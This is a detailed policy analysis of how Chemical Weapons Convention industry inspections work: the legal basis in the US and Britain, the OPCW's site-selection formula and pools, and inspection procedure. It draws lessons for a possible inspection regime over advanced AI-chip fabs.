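The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies as well as individuals against unreasonable searches. To search a place for evidence of a crime, officials normally need a warrant from a judge, who must find "probable cause", meaning a fair probability that the evidence is there. A routine OPCW inspection cannot pass this test because it is not based on any suspicion.

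Lawyers saw two ways around the problem. One was an exception for industries that the government already regulates closely. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Supreme Court let safety inspectors enter mines without a warrant. Mining had a bad accident record, and the law required at least four inspections a year for underground mines and two for surface mines, so owners knew what to expect. *New York v. Burger* (1987) later required "certainty and regularity" in how officials applied such a scheme.

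Edward Tanzman, a legal scholar at Argonne National Laboratory, doubted that chemical plants qualified. He suggested that American officials could first set up their own regular inspections, which would lower the privacy companies could reasonably expect. The government would then have had to carry out thousands of domestic inspections, which industry would have hated, to justify a much smaller number of international ones.

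The other option was an administrative warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant if a business refused them entry, but they only had to show that they had chosen the business under a general and neutral plan. Critics objected that the OPCW's plan would not be entirely neutral, because it would choose plants partly by how easily someone could misuse them. Supporters replied that this was very different from suspecting a particular owner, and that courts would probably judge a treaty less strictly than a domestic regulation.

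Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which Congress passed in October 1998, the government must first ask for the owner's consent to an inspection. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials apply for an administrative warrant. Challenge inspections, unlike routine ones, rest on suspicion, so if the owner refuses one, officials need a criminal warrant and probable cause. The accusing state might then have to share secret intelligence with an American court. If the judge refused the warrant, the United States could argue that it had still complied with the treaty, which lets a state take its constitutional rules on searches into account during a challenge inspection. The treaty has no equivalent clause for most routine inspections.

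The Commerce Department manages inspections at private plants. The State Department, as the US National Authority, sends the company written notice of an inspection, while Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asks whether the company consents and whether it wants help preparing. If the company refuses, officials will seek an administrative warrant, according to the BIS *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*. They have little time to get one, because the OPCW gives only 48 hours' notice before arriving at a Schedule 2 site and 120 hours' notice for Schedule 3 plants and other chemical production facilities.

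A government host team accompanies the inspectors, and its leader decides whether their requests for access are reasonable. Bureau of Industry and Security regulations let the owner of a Schedule 3 plant or an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF) insist on a facility agreement, which the treaty leaves optional, and comment on the draft. The company must report its inspection costs within 90 days.

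Companies had also feared that treaty inspections would be used to find pollution or worker safety violations. Pillsbury advised its clients to keep environmental and safety officials off the site during inspections, and Congress wrote that exclusion into the Act.

The Act also lets the President refuse any inspection that he decides could threaten national security. The Convention contains no such exception, even for challenge inspections, so a refusal could be legal under US law and still break the treaty. No president appears to have used this power against an industry inspection, but having it still makes it awkward for the United States to object if another government turns inspectors away.

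Congress also barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the United States. The treaty lets them send a sample away for more sophisticated testing if the results at the plant are inconclusive, but the Director-General must choose a laboratory in the United States for American samples. A government that already suspected the United States might not trust the results. The ban protects companies from foreign chemists who might find traces of a valuable catalyst. But the regulations already limit the analysis to checking for undeclared scheduled chemicals, unless the government consults the company and agrees otherwise, so it is unclear how much protection the ban adds.

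OPCW inspectors first visited an American commercial plant in May 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. The Senate had approved the treaty on 24 April 1997, five days before it came into force, and the first declarations were due a month later. Pillsbury warned that the deadlines would probably slip, since the House of Representatives did not yet have a bill. Congress took another eighteen months to pass the Act, and the Commerce Department published its regulations at the end of 1999. In the meantime, the United States, which had about a third of the world's chemical capacity, left companies in other countries to be the test cases.

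### Britain's simpler statute

Britain passed its Chemical Weapons Act in 1996, before the treaty took effect. The act requires companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to give the government information on request and to admit OPCW inspectors. For each inspection, a minister signs an authorisation that gives the named inspectors the rights of access set out in the treaty. Obstructing the inspectors is an offence. Inspectors don't need a judge's warrant, because Britain has no written constitution that would require one.

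By the end of 1999, British sites had received eight inspections for Schedule 2 chemicals and one for Schedule 3, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. No American company had yet been inspected. By the end of 2025, British sites had received a total of 149 inspections for Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and unscheduled organic chemicals. About 350 organisations a year now deal with the National Authority.

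The British approach is faster, but American courts would reject it. The American approach gives a company a chance to refuse, which may have made the law easier for industry to accept. Either can work if someone has the legal power to let inspectors in when the owner refuses.

### Countries without a full law

Many governments still lack that power. The OPCW reported that in November 2025, 131 member states had comprehensive national legislation and 62, nearly a third, had partial laws or none. The Marshall Islands, the Philippines and Samoa had joined the states with comprehensive legislation during the previous year. At three countries a year, the rest would need about two decades.

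The figure of 62 probably overstates the problem for industry inspections, since many of those states have few or no chemical plants. A state can host an inspection without a special law if the plant's owner cooperates. But without such a law, officials may have no legal way to require access when an owner refuses, and they may be unable to prosecute a trader who sells precursors to a weapons maker.

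### What this implies for fabs

Most countries with advanced fabs already have experience giving international inspectors a legal right of entry, because the United States, Japan, South Korea, Ireland and China all belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes a system with a joint meeting of ministries in the central government and further bodies at the local level. These countries would still need new laws, because the right to inspect for chemical weapons does not cover counting wafers, but their officials could use the existing arrangements as a model.

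The largest gap is Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's leading chips. Taiwan cannot join the Convention because the United Nations does not treat it as a state. The IAEA has nevertheless inspected Taiwan's nuclear sites under a 1971 agreement that also includes the United States. A fab agreement would need a similar arrangement that China would tolerate. Israel, where Intel has a large fab, is also outside the Convention because it signed but never ratified it.

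In the United States, inspections of fabs might satisfy the Fourth Amendment more easily than inspections of chemical plants. There are so few advanced fabs that a law could set a fixed number of yearly visits to each, much as the law upheld in *Donovan v. Dewey* did for mines. Courts might still hesitate to allow inspections without a warrant, because chip-making has no comparable record of worker deaths. An administrative warrant would be safer, and a rule that inspectors visit every covered fab would easily qualify as the kind of neutral plan that can justify one.

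Export controls would cause more trouble. In 1993, US law required an export licence before some foreign nationals could inspect an American chemical plant, and getting one could take six months. American rules now restrict advanced chip-making technology much more tightly, and showing it to a foreign engineer can count as exporting it. Without an exemption, a Chinese inspector might be unable to enter an Intel fab legally, even if the agreement clearly gave China the right to take part.

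To implement the Convention, governments had to reach thousands of chemical companies, many of which ignored the invitation, and industry associations did much of the outreach. A fab agreement could start with calls to a few companies. But it would struggle if TSMC opposed it, especially as Taiwan's economy depends so heavily on the company, whereas no single chemical company could have stopped the Convention by refusing to cooperate. A foundry also holds its customers' designs, so Nvidia and Apple would want a say before anyone inspected the lines that make their chips.

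Chip companies have less reason than chemical companies did to worry about their reputation, since few people blame a fab for what an AI system does. They might instead accept inspections in return for trade. American export controls have cost chip firms sales in China, and an agreement could let them sell declared chips to members under inspection. They would probably also insist, as the chemical associations did in 1991, that their competitors face the same inspections, because TSMC has little reason to open its fabs if SMIC's stay closed.

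Governments could start with trial inspections well before they agree on a text. The Luling test would be worth repeating in a working fab, with a mock inspection team that includes an engineer from another company who tries to learn as much as possible about the process. If the engineer learned little of value, TSMC would have better evidence that its secrets were safe than any promise of confidentiality could give it. If the engineer learned more, the negotiators would know which parts of the fab to cover up.

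## Choosing which sites to inspect

In 2015 the OPCW was entitled to inspect any of 4,278 other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), and its budget paid for 169 inspections. At that rate, inspecting each facility once would take about 25 years. The figures come from *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015), a talk for diplomats on how the Technical Secretariat chooses sites.

Inspectors return to a Schedule 2 site as often as its risk seems to warrant, whereas the Secretariat picks Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs in a weighted random draw.

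### Risk for Schedule 2, a draw for Schedule 3

Every Schedule 2 site above the verification threshold is due an initial inspection, where inspectors assess the risk it poses. Under Part VII of the Verification Annex, they consider how toxic the chemicals and end products are, how much the site stores, what its plants could produce, and how easily the owner could switch to making toxic chemicals and filling containers with them. This assessment determines how often they return. The government and the OPCW also normally conclude a facility agreement, which sets the terms for later visits.

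In the Industry Cluster, a set of informal talks on industry inspections, governments and the Secretariat discuss how a site's risk assessment should determine the number of years between inspections. By November 2023 they had agreed on how often to inspect sites that handle the precursors in part B of Schedule 2, an agreement that India (2023) welcomed. But repeat visits had fallen behind schedule, and India (2024) described further talks aimed at reducing a backlog of Schedule 2 inspections. The pandemic probably contributed to the backlog, since it prevented most industry inspections in 2020 and 2021.

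The Secretariat has chosen Schedule 3 sites by a random draw that the Executive Council approved in December 1999. By the end of 2012, inspectors had made 367 visits, and every state with declarable Schedule 3 plants had received at least one, according to the OPCW's *Updated Assessment of a Methodology* (2013). By then, however, few unvisited sites were left in most countries. Nearly half of the 412 sites open to inspection were in one country, which the OPCW did not name. Inspectors had never visited 154 of the 412, and fewer than 20 of those were outside that country.

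The Secretariat had planned 29 Schedule 3 inspections for 2013, 20 of them at new sites. Soon all 20 would have been in one country. Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs share a limit of 20 inspections per country each year, so none would have been left for that country's many OCPFs. Adding more repeat visits elsewhere would also have been a problem, because a state's only Schedule 3 site might have been inspected more than once in three years. The Secretariat recommended cutting the total to 19, the number in the 2015 budget.

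### From equal odds to a weighted draw

OCPF inspections began in 2000. The Secretariat randomly selected a country, with equal odds for each, and then a plant within it. The owner of a country's only declared plant could therefore expect repeated inspections, while most plants in a country with a thousand would probably never be inspected.

In 2007 the Director-General replaced this with a single draw among plants, starting with the 2008 inspections. A plant's chance of being selected now depended on how many plants its country had declared and on a score for the plant's relevance to the Convention. Some governments still wanted more precise targeting. The member states' 2008 conference to review the treaty noted that inspections should go to more relevant plants, and the Executive Council took the same view in 2010.

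Two ambassadors then led talks on a revision. They recommended better targeting, provided that no government would have to declare more than it already did. The Director-General accepted their proposal. The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) sets out the resulting method, which has governed site selection since January 2012.

Part IX of the Verification Annex requires three factors to influence the draw: fair geographical distribution, the information the Secretariat holds about each plant, and proposals from member states. The OPCW calls this method an interim measure because it leaves out the proposals. The treaty left member states to agree later on a basis for making them, and they have not done so. A government that could propose plants in a rival's territory would be quietly accusing that rival without the political risk of requesting a challenge inspection,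 and others would understandably object. The OPCW still called the method interim in March 2023, more than eleven years after it took effect.

### The A15 score

The Secretariat gives each OCPF a relevance score, called the A15 value, by multiplying five factors:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

| Factor | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| N | Plants on the site that make unscheduled organic chemicals | The number of plants |
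| M | Yearly production | 1 for 200 to 1,000 tonnes; 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 for 10,000 tonnes or more |
| G | Type of product | 1 for soap, paint or fertiliser; 3 for plastics; 7 for medicines or pesticides |
| P | Whether the site has a PSF plant | 1 if it has none; 7 if it has at least one |
| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if there was none in the past ten years; otherwise the years since the last one, divided by ten |

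A hypothetical pesticide site has four plants, at least one of them a PSF plant. It produces 5,000 tonnes a year and has never been inspected. Its score is 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1, or 1,176, where the 8 is four to the power of 1.5. Two years after an inspection, A would be 0.2 and the score would fall to about 235. A site with a single urea plant making half a million tonnes a year scores 1, because every factor is 1.

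M rises and then falls as production increases, so the largest producers count no more than the smallest. The OPCW document gives no reason for this, but it fits the difficulty of converting bulk plants to weapons work. A pesticide maker that expanded from 9,000 to 11,000 tonnes would cut its score by two-thirds, even though it would be no less capable of making a nerve agent.

The Secretariat developed the first version of the formula in 2000. The 2011 revision changed only G, after inspectors had seen enough plants to judge which kinds of product were made with relevant equipment. Inspectors could learn more about a plant from its reactors and pipework than from its product group, but the revision could not include a factor for equipment because that would have required new information in declarations, which governments had ruled out.

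### Four pools

Each year the Secretariat ranks each country's uninspected plants by score and sorts them into three worldwide pools. The top third from each country go into pool A, the middle third into pool B and the bottom third into pool C. Plants that have already been inspected go into pool D.

The Director-General decides what share of inspections to reserve for repeat visits to plants in pool D. The share was 5 per cent until 2011 and had reached 20 per cent by 2015, which meant 34 repeat visits and 135 first visits that year. Of the first visits, 85 per cent go to plants in pool A, 10 per cent to pool B and 5 per cent to pool C. The Secretariat keeps pools B and C in the draw as a deterrent, so that no owner can be sure of escaping inspection.

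The pools are about equal in size, so an average plant in pool A is around 17 times as likely to be inspected as one in pool C. This difference accounts for most of the targeting. But plants are ranked only within their own country, so a plant's pool depends on the other plants there. If a country has 30 uninspected plants and all of them make pesticides in flexible equipment, ten may still end up in pool C. A soap factory in another country can reach pool A because the other plants there score even lower.

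Pool D also changes the meaning of the A factor. Every plant in the other three pools has an A of 1, because none has been inspected. The pesticide maker's fall from 1,176 to 235 therefore affects only its odds of selection relative to other plants that inspectors have already visited.

The Secretariat makes the draw in the autumn for the following year. Its staff check the data, ask governments about doubtful entries and run several simulations. They then freeze the data, and the Director-General runs the program that makes the official selection. A government that declares its plants late may keep them out of the draw.

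This timetable adds to the delay caused by declarations. An OCPF that opened in January 2026 might not enter the draw until autumn 2027 or be first inspected until 2028.

### How geography outweighs the score

Within a pool, a plant's chance of selection has two parts with equal weight, one geographical and one technical. For the geographical part, each country earns one point plus half the square root of the number of plants (n) it has in the pool:

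geographical points = 1 + √n ÷ 2

A country with 100 plants earns 6 points and a country with 1,600 earns 21. Each country's plants share its points equally, so each of the 100 gets 0.06 of a point and each of the 1,600 gets about 0.013. If a country has only one plant in the pool, that plant gets 1.5 points.

The technical part uses the same formula, with the total of the country's A15 values in place of n. Each plant receives a share of these points in proportion to its own score. The Secretariat then converts the plant's points from each part into a share of the world total and averages the two shares. This average is the plant's chance of being selected in any one draw from the pool.

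The square root greatly reduces the effect of the A15 score. Suppose that one country has a single plant in the pool, with a score of 1, and another has 100 plants that each score 1,176. The single plant gets 1.5 technical points, while the other country gets about 172, or 1.7 for each plant. A score more than a thousand times as high therefore raises a plant's technical points by only about 15 per cent. The single plant also gets 25 times as many geographical points as each of the others, so it is more likely to be chosen overall, even though the formula rates its relevance about as low as possible.

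The yearly cap further limits inspections in countries with large chemical industries. A country may receive three inspections plus 5 per cent of the number of Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs it has declared, up to a maximum of 20, which it reaches at 340 sites. A country with 1,600 sites would be entitled to 83 inspections under the percentage rule but can receive only 20, so each site would wait at least 80 years on average. A country with 100 sites can receive eight, so the average wait would be at least twelve and a half years. No OCPF may have more than two inspections in a year.

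When the draw picks more sites in a country than the cap allows, the Secretariat gives the extra inspections to sites in other countries, in the order drawn. In 2013 this moved some visits from high-scoring plants to medium-scoring ones, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2014), one of a yearly series.

### Results since 2012

The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), the newest report found in that series, covers the selection for 2022. Plants with an A15 value of 100 or more made up 22 per cent of all inspectable OCPFs but 40 per cent of those selected. These figures are based on a full plan of 162 inspections, although the 2022 budget covered only 110.

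| Year of planned inspection | High-scoring plants, share of all OCPFs | High-scoring plants, share of inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 16% | 26% |
| 2019 | 16% | 31% |
| 2021 | 22% | 37% |
| 2022 | 22% | 40% |

The figures for the earlier years are from the OPCW's 2019, 2020 and 2022 performance reports. Much of the improvement after 2019 reflects a larger supply of high-scoring plants, since the ratio of their share of inspections to their share of all plants barely changed. The results are also well below the Secretariat's original forecast, made in 2011, that 54 per cent of inspections would go to high-scoring plants. The share was 50 per cent in 2012 and had fallen to 45 per cent by 2013. It later declined partly because inspectors visited many of the best candidates early, and those plants then moved to pool D.

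Most of the targeting that remains comes from dividing plants into pools. Within pool A, the Secretariat has found year after year that the score has little effect. In 2022, plants scoring 100 or more made up 37 per cent of the pool and 42 per cent of the plants selected from it. Plants scoring below 10 made up 14 per cent of the pool and 25 per cent of the selection, so the least relevant plants were selected more often than they would have been in a lottery with equal odds. The geographical points probably explain this, because low-scoring plants in pool A tend to be in countries with few plants, where each plant gets more weight.

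In 2020 the Secretariat concluded that the method only partly achieved its goals. It recommended improvements, including changing the probability calculation to favour the most relevant plants within each pool. Two years later it reported that the method did achieve its goals. The weakness within the pools remained, so the 2020 conclusion seems more accurate.

In October 2011, the Executive Council set separate targets for geographical coverage. Each year, inspectors should visit at least half of the states with inspectable industrial sites, and if possible 60 per cent, and no state should go much longer than eight years without an inspection. The Secretariat has met the 50 per cent target but not the 60 per cent one. Its selections covered 52 per cent of these states in 2019, 56 per cent in 2021 and 53 per cent in 2022.

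Even this level has been difficult to maintain. The number of states with inspections of other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) fell from 47 in 2016 to 37 in 2019. The Secretariat then adjusted the selection method, and its plan for 2020 included 46 states, but it warned that the improvement was unlikely to last. By the 2022 selection, the number had fallen to 41.

States with small chemical industries are running out of uninspected plants, much as they did under Schedule 3. By 2022, three-quarters of the 79 states with inspectable sites had almost no uninspected OCPFs left, and the Secretariat expected that soon only four or five states would have many left. The largest of these states' industries had up to about 350 plants in each of pools A, B and C, or perhaps a thousand in total. At 20 inspections a year, inspecting a thousand plants once each would take 50 years.

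Inspections have shifted towards Asian states as a result. In 2013 Asian states had 58 per cent of the inspectable OCPFs and received 41 per cent of the inspections, while the group of Western European and other states had 31 per cent of the plants and received 43 per cent of the inspections. In the 2022 selection the Asian share of inspections was 51 per cent and the Western share 32 per cent, although the distribution of plants had hardly changed.

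Some governments have complained that inspectors return to the same plants too soon. Since 2019 the selection method has made an early return less likely, and the average gap between visits has grown. The Secretariat also tries to avoid extra inspections of sites that fall into more than one category. For example, if inspectors have visited a site under the Schedule 2 rules, the Secretariat treats it as already inspected in the OCPF draw and places it in pool D.

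### Targeting or even spread

Supporters of targeting can argue that a visit to a urea plant takes time that inspectors could spend at a plant with flexible reactors. On this view, it makes little sense to give a low-scoring plant a better chance of selection because its country has few other plants. The cap makes matters worse because it limits inspections in the countries with the most uninspected plants.

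One argument for spreading inspections evenly is that the treaty requires fair geographical distribution. If the Secretariat followed the score alone, a few countries with large pesticide and pharmaceutical industries would host most of the visits, and their companies would bear costs that competitors elsewhere avoided. An even spread also helps somewhat with deterrence, because if inspectors never visited low-scoring plants, those plants would be an obvious place for a government to hide a weapons programme.

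India, which has a large chemical industry, has been open to reviewing the existing method. In 2023, it hoped that governments would go on to review how the OPCW assesses risk at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. In a later, undated statement to the Executive Council's 108th session, it supported adapting inspections to a growing industry and new technology, provided that they did not hamper economic development.

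India has been firmer about who may change the rules. In October 2024 it accepted that governments might review the Schedule 2 risk method "in line with the Convention". By November 2025 India (2025) was saying that any review also needed the consensus of member states. Four months later India (2026) applied the same condition to how inspections are divided among the categories of site. A consensus rule favours whatever method is already in use, because any government can block a change.

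The 2011 compromise gave something to both sides, but more to the side that wanted inspections spread evenly. The pools shift inspections toward high-scoring plants, but the square roots and the cap then shift many of them back toward an even spread. The ban on new information in declarations also protected countries from more accurate scores. A better test of relevance would probably have to start by lifting that ban, because refining the probabilities can't make up for how little a product code and a production range reveal about a plant.

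### Choosing among fabs

If a fab agreement copied the Convention's cap, a state with 40 covered fabs could receive at most five inspections a year (three plus 5 per cent of 40). At that rate, inspectors would visit each fab once every eight years on average, and Nvidia would release about eight generations of AI chips in that time. If sites were drawn at random each year regardless of past inspections, about a third of the fabs would still be waiting for a first visit after eight years.

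The geographical formula would also produce strange results. If one country had 40 fabs and another had only one, the lone fab would get about 14 times as many geographical points as each of the 40. That might be reasonable if other governments distrusted the lone fab's government, but the formula would give the fab the same weight whether they did or not.

The OPCW has to sample because it has thousands of plants to cover, but inspectors could visit every advanced fab. Visiting each of the 40 fabs four times a year would take 160 inspections, and the OPCW carried out 200 Article VI inspections worldwide in 2025. The comparison is rough because a fab inspection might take more people or days. Still, an inspectorate about the size of the OPCW's could plausibly cover every fab in Tiers 1 and 2 of the illustrative scheme, and the argument over which fabs to inspect would then matter much less.

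Inspectors could then randomise the dates instead of the sites. The Convention's A factor would be a poor guide, because it makes a plant less likely to be selected just after an inspection. A fab inspected on Monday should be as likely as any other to be inspected the following week. Otherwise its managers could start an undeclared production run as soon as the inspectors left.

A relevance score would still help the inspectorate decide where to make extra visits or spend more days. It should depend mainly on how many wafers a month the fab could process at the transistor density that covered chips need, which would combine the roles of N and P for chemical plants. Output should also count, but the score should not fall for the largest producers as M does, because a one per cent diversion can hide more wafers at a large fab than at a small one.

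The product factor should give a higher score to a fab that makes large server processors than to one that makes camera sensors, because the first already uses much of the process that an AI chip requires. A foundry with hundreds of customers should probably score higher than a fab with a single product, since a misdescribed wafer would be harder to notice among many designs. New lithography machines or an unexplained rise in scrapped wafers could raise a fab's score temporarily.

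Negotiators should agree on the site-selection score and the contents of declarations together. If governments fix the declarations first, the inspectorate may find, as the OPCW did, that it cannot ask for the facts that would best distinguish sites. The score's first weights would be guesses in any case. The OPCW revised its product factor after a decade of inspections, but a fab inspectorate that visited every site could collect comparable evidence within a year or two.

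Publishing the formula would reassure governments that the inspectorate was not singling them out, but it would also let companies calculate how to lower their scores. A foundry might divide production between two legally separate sites, or keep output just below the level at which its score jumps. Treating neighbouring buildings as one fab would prevent much of the splitting, and scores that rise smoothly with output would reduce the incentive to stay just below a jump.

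The agreement should also state who can change the number of visits, and by what majority. Under a consensus rule, one state with many fabs could keep an outdated schedule in force for years. It would have a strong reason to, since quarterly inspections of every fab would bring it 160 visits a year, compared with five under the Convention's cap. It would probably accept the larger number only if the agreement limited the length of each visit.

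## Carrying out an inspection

The Convention limits the length of visits as well as their number. Inspectors may spend up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site and 24 hours at a Schedule 3 site or an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF). They can stay longer only if the host government agrees.

The treaty's Verification Annex contains the rules for inspections. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part II* gives the rules common to every inspection, and Parts VII, VIII and IX add rules for Schedule 2 sites, Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, respectively. None of these parts specifies a team size, so the table uses the numbers that the CWC UK National Authority gives British companies.

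| Type of site | Minimum notice before arrival at the plant | Maximum length | Usual team | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | 96 hours | 2 to 4 inspectors, up to 6 with sampling | Quantities match the declaration; no Schedule 1 chemicals beyond those the treaty permits; no diversion of Schedule 2 chemicals to banned uses |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | 24 hours | As above | Activities match the declaration; no Schedule 1 chemicals beyond those the treaty permits |
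| OCPF | 120 hours | 24 hours | As above | As for Schedule 3 |

The aims for Schedule 3 leave out diversion, which is odd given how easily someone could misuse a chemical like phosgene. Read literally, Part VIII has inspectors at a phosgene plant check only whether its activities match the declaration and whether it is making a more dangerous chemical. In practice, inspectors seem to go further. According to the British guide for companies, they usually check for diversion of any scheduled chemical, and they trace quantities at Schedule 3 sites too. But they may see the records at those sites only if both sides agree that it would help, so an unfriendly government could hold them to the narrower aims in Part VIII.

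### From notice to arrival

Suppose a company makes 300 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, sells most of it and turns the rest into ink on the same site. Inspectors are due at the gate at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The OPCW must notify the government by 9 a.m. on Saturday, and the government has one hour to acknowledge the notice. The notice includes the site, the type of inspection, the inspectors' names, and when and where they will arrive in the country.

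British officials telephone the company as soon as they receive the notice. India sends an advance team to help the company prepare, according to *Verification*, a guide by its National Authority (NACWC). In *Inspections*, Singapore Customs also promises a preparatory visit and assures companies that routine inspections are cooperative and "not investigative".

The government cannot object to individual inspectors at this stage. It can reject anyone on the OPCW's list of proposed inspectors in advance, without giving a reason, but an objection to someone already accepted takes effect only after 30 days. This prevents a government from removing inspectors from a team already on its way.

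Every member state names airports or other points of entry from which inspectors can reach any site within 12 hours. A team due at the plant on Monday morning might land on Sunday night. In Britain, two officials from the energy department and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down usually escort the team. The escorts open the inspection mandate, which contains instructions signed by the Director-General, and check the inspectors' passports. They also compare the team's equipment with a list that the member states have approved, and can exclude anything that does not match. Inspectors have much the same legal protection as diplomats, and officials may not search their papers.

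A dishonest company could use two days' notice to move drums or lock away documents, but it probably could not remove a production line without leaving traces or rewrite three years of accounts consistently in that time.

### The first day

The visit begins with a company briefing, which may last up to three hours, although British officials find that one hour is usually enough. The company shows a map of the site, describes what each plant does, and explains how it arrived at the figures in its declaration. It also lists any other scheduled chemicals on site and goes through the safety rules.

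The briefing does not count towards the 96 hours, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. If the briefing at the thiodiglycol plant ended at noon on Monday, the inspectors would have until noon on Friday. They could ask to work through the night, but they try to keep to the site's normal hours, according to the British guide. With eight-hour days, they would work for about 32 of the 96 hours, or about eight of the 24 hours allowed at an OCPF.

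The team also needs a room it can lock. Inspectors seal the door whenever they leave, including overnight, to protect their equipment and the company's documents. They report to The Hague at the end of each day.

The inspectors then take a quick tour of the site, which the American handbook calls a "windshield tour", and draw up an inspection plan listing the areas they want to see and in what order. American guidance puts the plan before the tour, British guidance puts it after, and some teams skip the tour. The company and its government discuss the plan with the inspectors, who may change it if, for example, the manager of one plant is free only on Wednesday. At a large site, the team may split into two groups.

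### Comparing the purpose with the equipment

During the physical inspection, the team follows the chemical through the site. At the thiodiglycol plant, inspectors would start where lorries deliver the raw materials and follow the pipes to the reactors, then to the storage tanks, the ink plant and the waste treatment works. They would look at valves, flow meters and control rooms. For the reactors, Part VII lists only the outside as an area they may inspect.

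Inspectors mainly check whether the equipment fits the company's declared purpose. According to the British guide, they commonly ask how many reactors have glass linings or corrosion-resistant alloys, what temperatures and pressures the reactors can handle, and whether they run in batches or continuously. They also ask about air filters, vapour detectors and high-security fencing. If one workshop at an ink plant had unusually elaborate filters, the company would need to explain why.

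Inspectors also ask to see places that have little to do with production, such as the medical room, the fire station, the security office and disused plants. They ask which medicines the first-aiders keep and where the nearest hospital is, because workers handling a nerve agent would need antidotes close by. The managers of a secret programme might prepare for an accident even if they kept its product out of the accounts.

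None of this equipment proves much by itself. A pesticide factory needs much of it for ordinary reasons, and inspectors may already have recorded it on their previous visit. The evidence is more useful when it conflicts with the company's account of its business, or when something has changed since the last visit.

### Checking the quantities

After the physical inspection, the team sits down with the company's records. At a Schedule 2 site it checks the declarations for the past three calendar years and the records up to the day of the visit. It can go back further if the company agrees. For each declared chemical, inspectors draw up a material balance:

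opening stock + production + purchases = closing stock + use on site + sales + waste and losses

Suppose that the thiodiglycol company began last year with 12 tonnes in its tanks, made 300 tonnes and bought none, so it had 312 tonnes to account for. Its records show that it sold 210 tonnes, used 82 in ink, sent 5 to waste treatment and had 13 left at the end of the year. These add up to 310 tonnes, so two tonnes are missing.

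The missing two tonnes could easily be a measurement error. If the plant's meters were accurate to within 1 per cent, its production figure alone could be wrong by three tonnes. But two tonnes is twice the amount that would require a company to declare its use of thiodiglycol, so a material balance at a large plant cannot rule out a diversion that would be significant at a small one.

Inspectors can narrow the gap by comparing records that different people made for different reasons. Batch sheets from the production floor should match raw material purchases, sales invoices should match delivery notes, and exports should match customs papers. Companies also have to produce their maintenance records. If a plant consumed raw materials in a week when it was supposedly closed for repairs, the company would have to explain what it was making.

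A determined government could falsify all these papers, particularly at a state-owned company. It would have to keep the false versions consistent for several years, and an inspector could still choose a tank and ask the staff to measure its contents.

The check at an OCPF is much simpler. The team confirms that one year's total output falls within the declared range and that the company has reported the right number of plants and type of product. Since the declaration does not have to name individual chemicals, inspectors have no declared quantity of any one product to trace.

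### Interviews and limits on inspectors

Inspectors can interview any member of staff, but only with a government representative in the room. The representative can object that a question is irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the team puts the question in writing, and it can record any refusal to answer in its report. Such interviews work well enough for finding out why a batch went wrong, but they are a poor way to uncover a state weapons programme, because the witness would have to expose the programme in front of one of that state's officials.

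Part II also bars inspectors from going beyond their mandate or operating any equipment. If they want to see a pump running, they have to ask the company to start it. They may not take photographs themselves, but they can have the company or its government take them, and can ask for another if the first is inadequate. Each side keeps a copy.

At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors may go beyond the declared plants to resolve an ambiguity. This access follows the site's facility agreement or, if there is none, the managed-access rules that protect secrets. At Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, inspectors have to agree with the government how much of the rest of the site they will see. The government may observe everything the inspectors do, but its escorts must not delay them.

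Under these rules, inspectors still choose which items to inspect within the scope of the visit, so the company cannot show them only its best-kept equipment and records.

### Preliminary findings and the final report

The team has 24 hours after the inspection to write up its preliminary findings and discuss them with the company and the government. At the thiodiglycol plant, it would have to finish by noon on Saturday. The preliminary findings show the declared figures beside the verified ones, and list the records the inspectors read, the buildings they entered and the people they interviewed. The company can correct mistakes and point out trade secrets. The team leader and a government official then sign the document. The official's signature acknowledges the contents but does not mean the government agrees with them.

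Before the team leaves, British officials check that it has erased its hard drives and is not taking any papers without the company's consent. Singapore likewise promises companies that they will get all their documents back.

Within 10 days of the inspection, the inspectors must prepare a final report containing only facts relevant to compliance. In practice it seems to take a little longer, since British and American guidance both tell companies to expect it in about two weeks. Back in The Hague, the team leader discusses the findings with supervisors and may revise them. Inspectors who disagree with their colleagues can attach their own observations. The government can add written comments, and the report and comments must reach the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection.

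The inspection report does not grade the plant pass or fail. It is confidential, which protects the company but also prevents outsiders from checking how thorough a visit was. The OPCW itself has had trouble using the reports. In *Verification* (2015), its scientific advisers recommended a new format that would let staff load complete reports into the organisation's database and search them.

### When a question stays open

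Inspectors are supposed to raise any ambiguity straight away with the government's representative, who must try to clear it up before the inspectors leave. If the question concerns a building or an object, they can ask for a photograph of it. If the question is still unanswered at the end of the visit, they notify the Secretariat immediately and describe the problem in their report.

The Secretariat sorts problems into three grades, according to the British guide. The mildest, "gather further information", covers small errors in a declaration, such as an old address or the wrong number of plants. These are common, especially on first visits and at OCPFs, and the company normally corrects them in its next declaration.

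An "issue requiring further attention" is more serious. It might be a plant that the company should have declared, a scheduled chemical missing from the declaration, or a production figure that is badly wrong. The company and its government have to act, usually by submitting a corrected declaration. The two missing tonnes of thiodiglycol would probably not reach this level if the meters could account for them, but an undeclared tank of it would.

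The Secretariat records an "uncertainty" when inspectors could not do their job, for example because the company lacked the records for a material balance or the team could not enter enough of the site to rule out Schedule 1 production. British officials describe such cases as very rare, and warn companies that they could be prosecuted for keeping poor records or refusing access. The other member states learn that the OPCW could not rule out weapons production, which is embarrassing for a government that has nothing to hide, even though an uncertainty is not evidence that anyone made a weapon.

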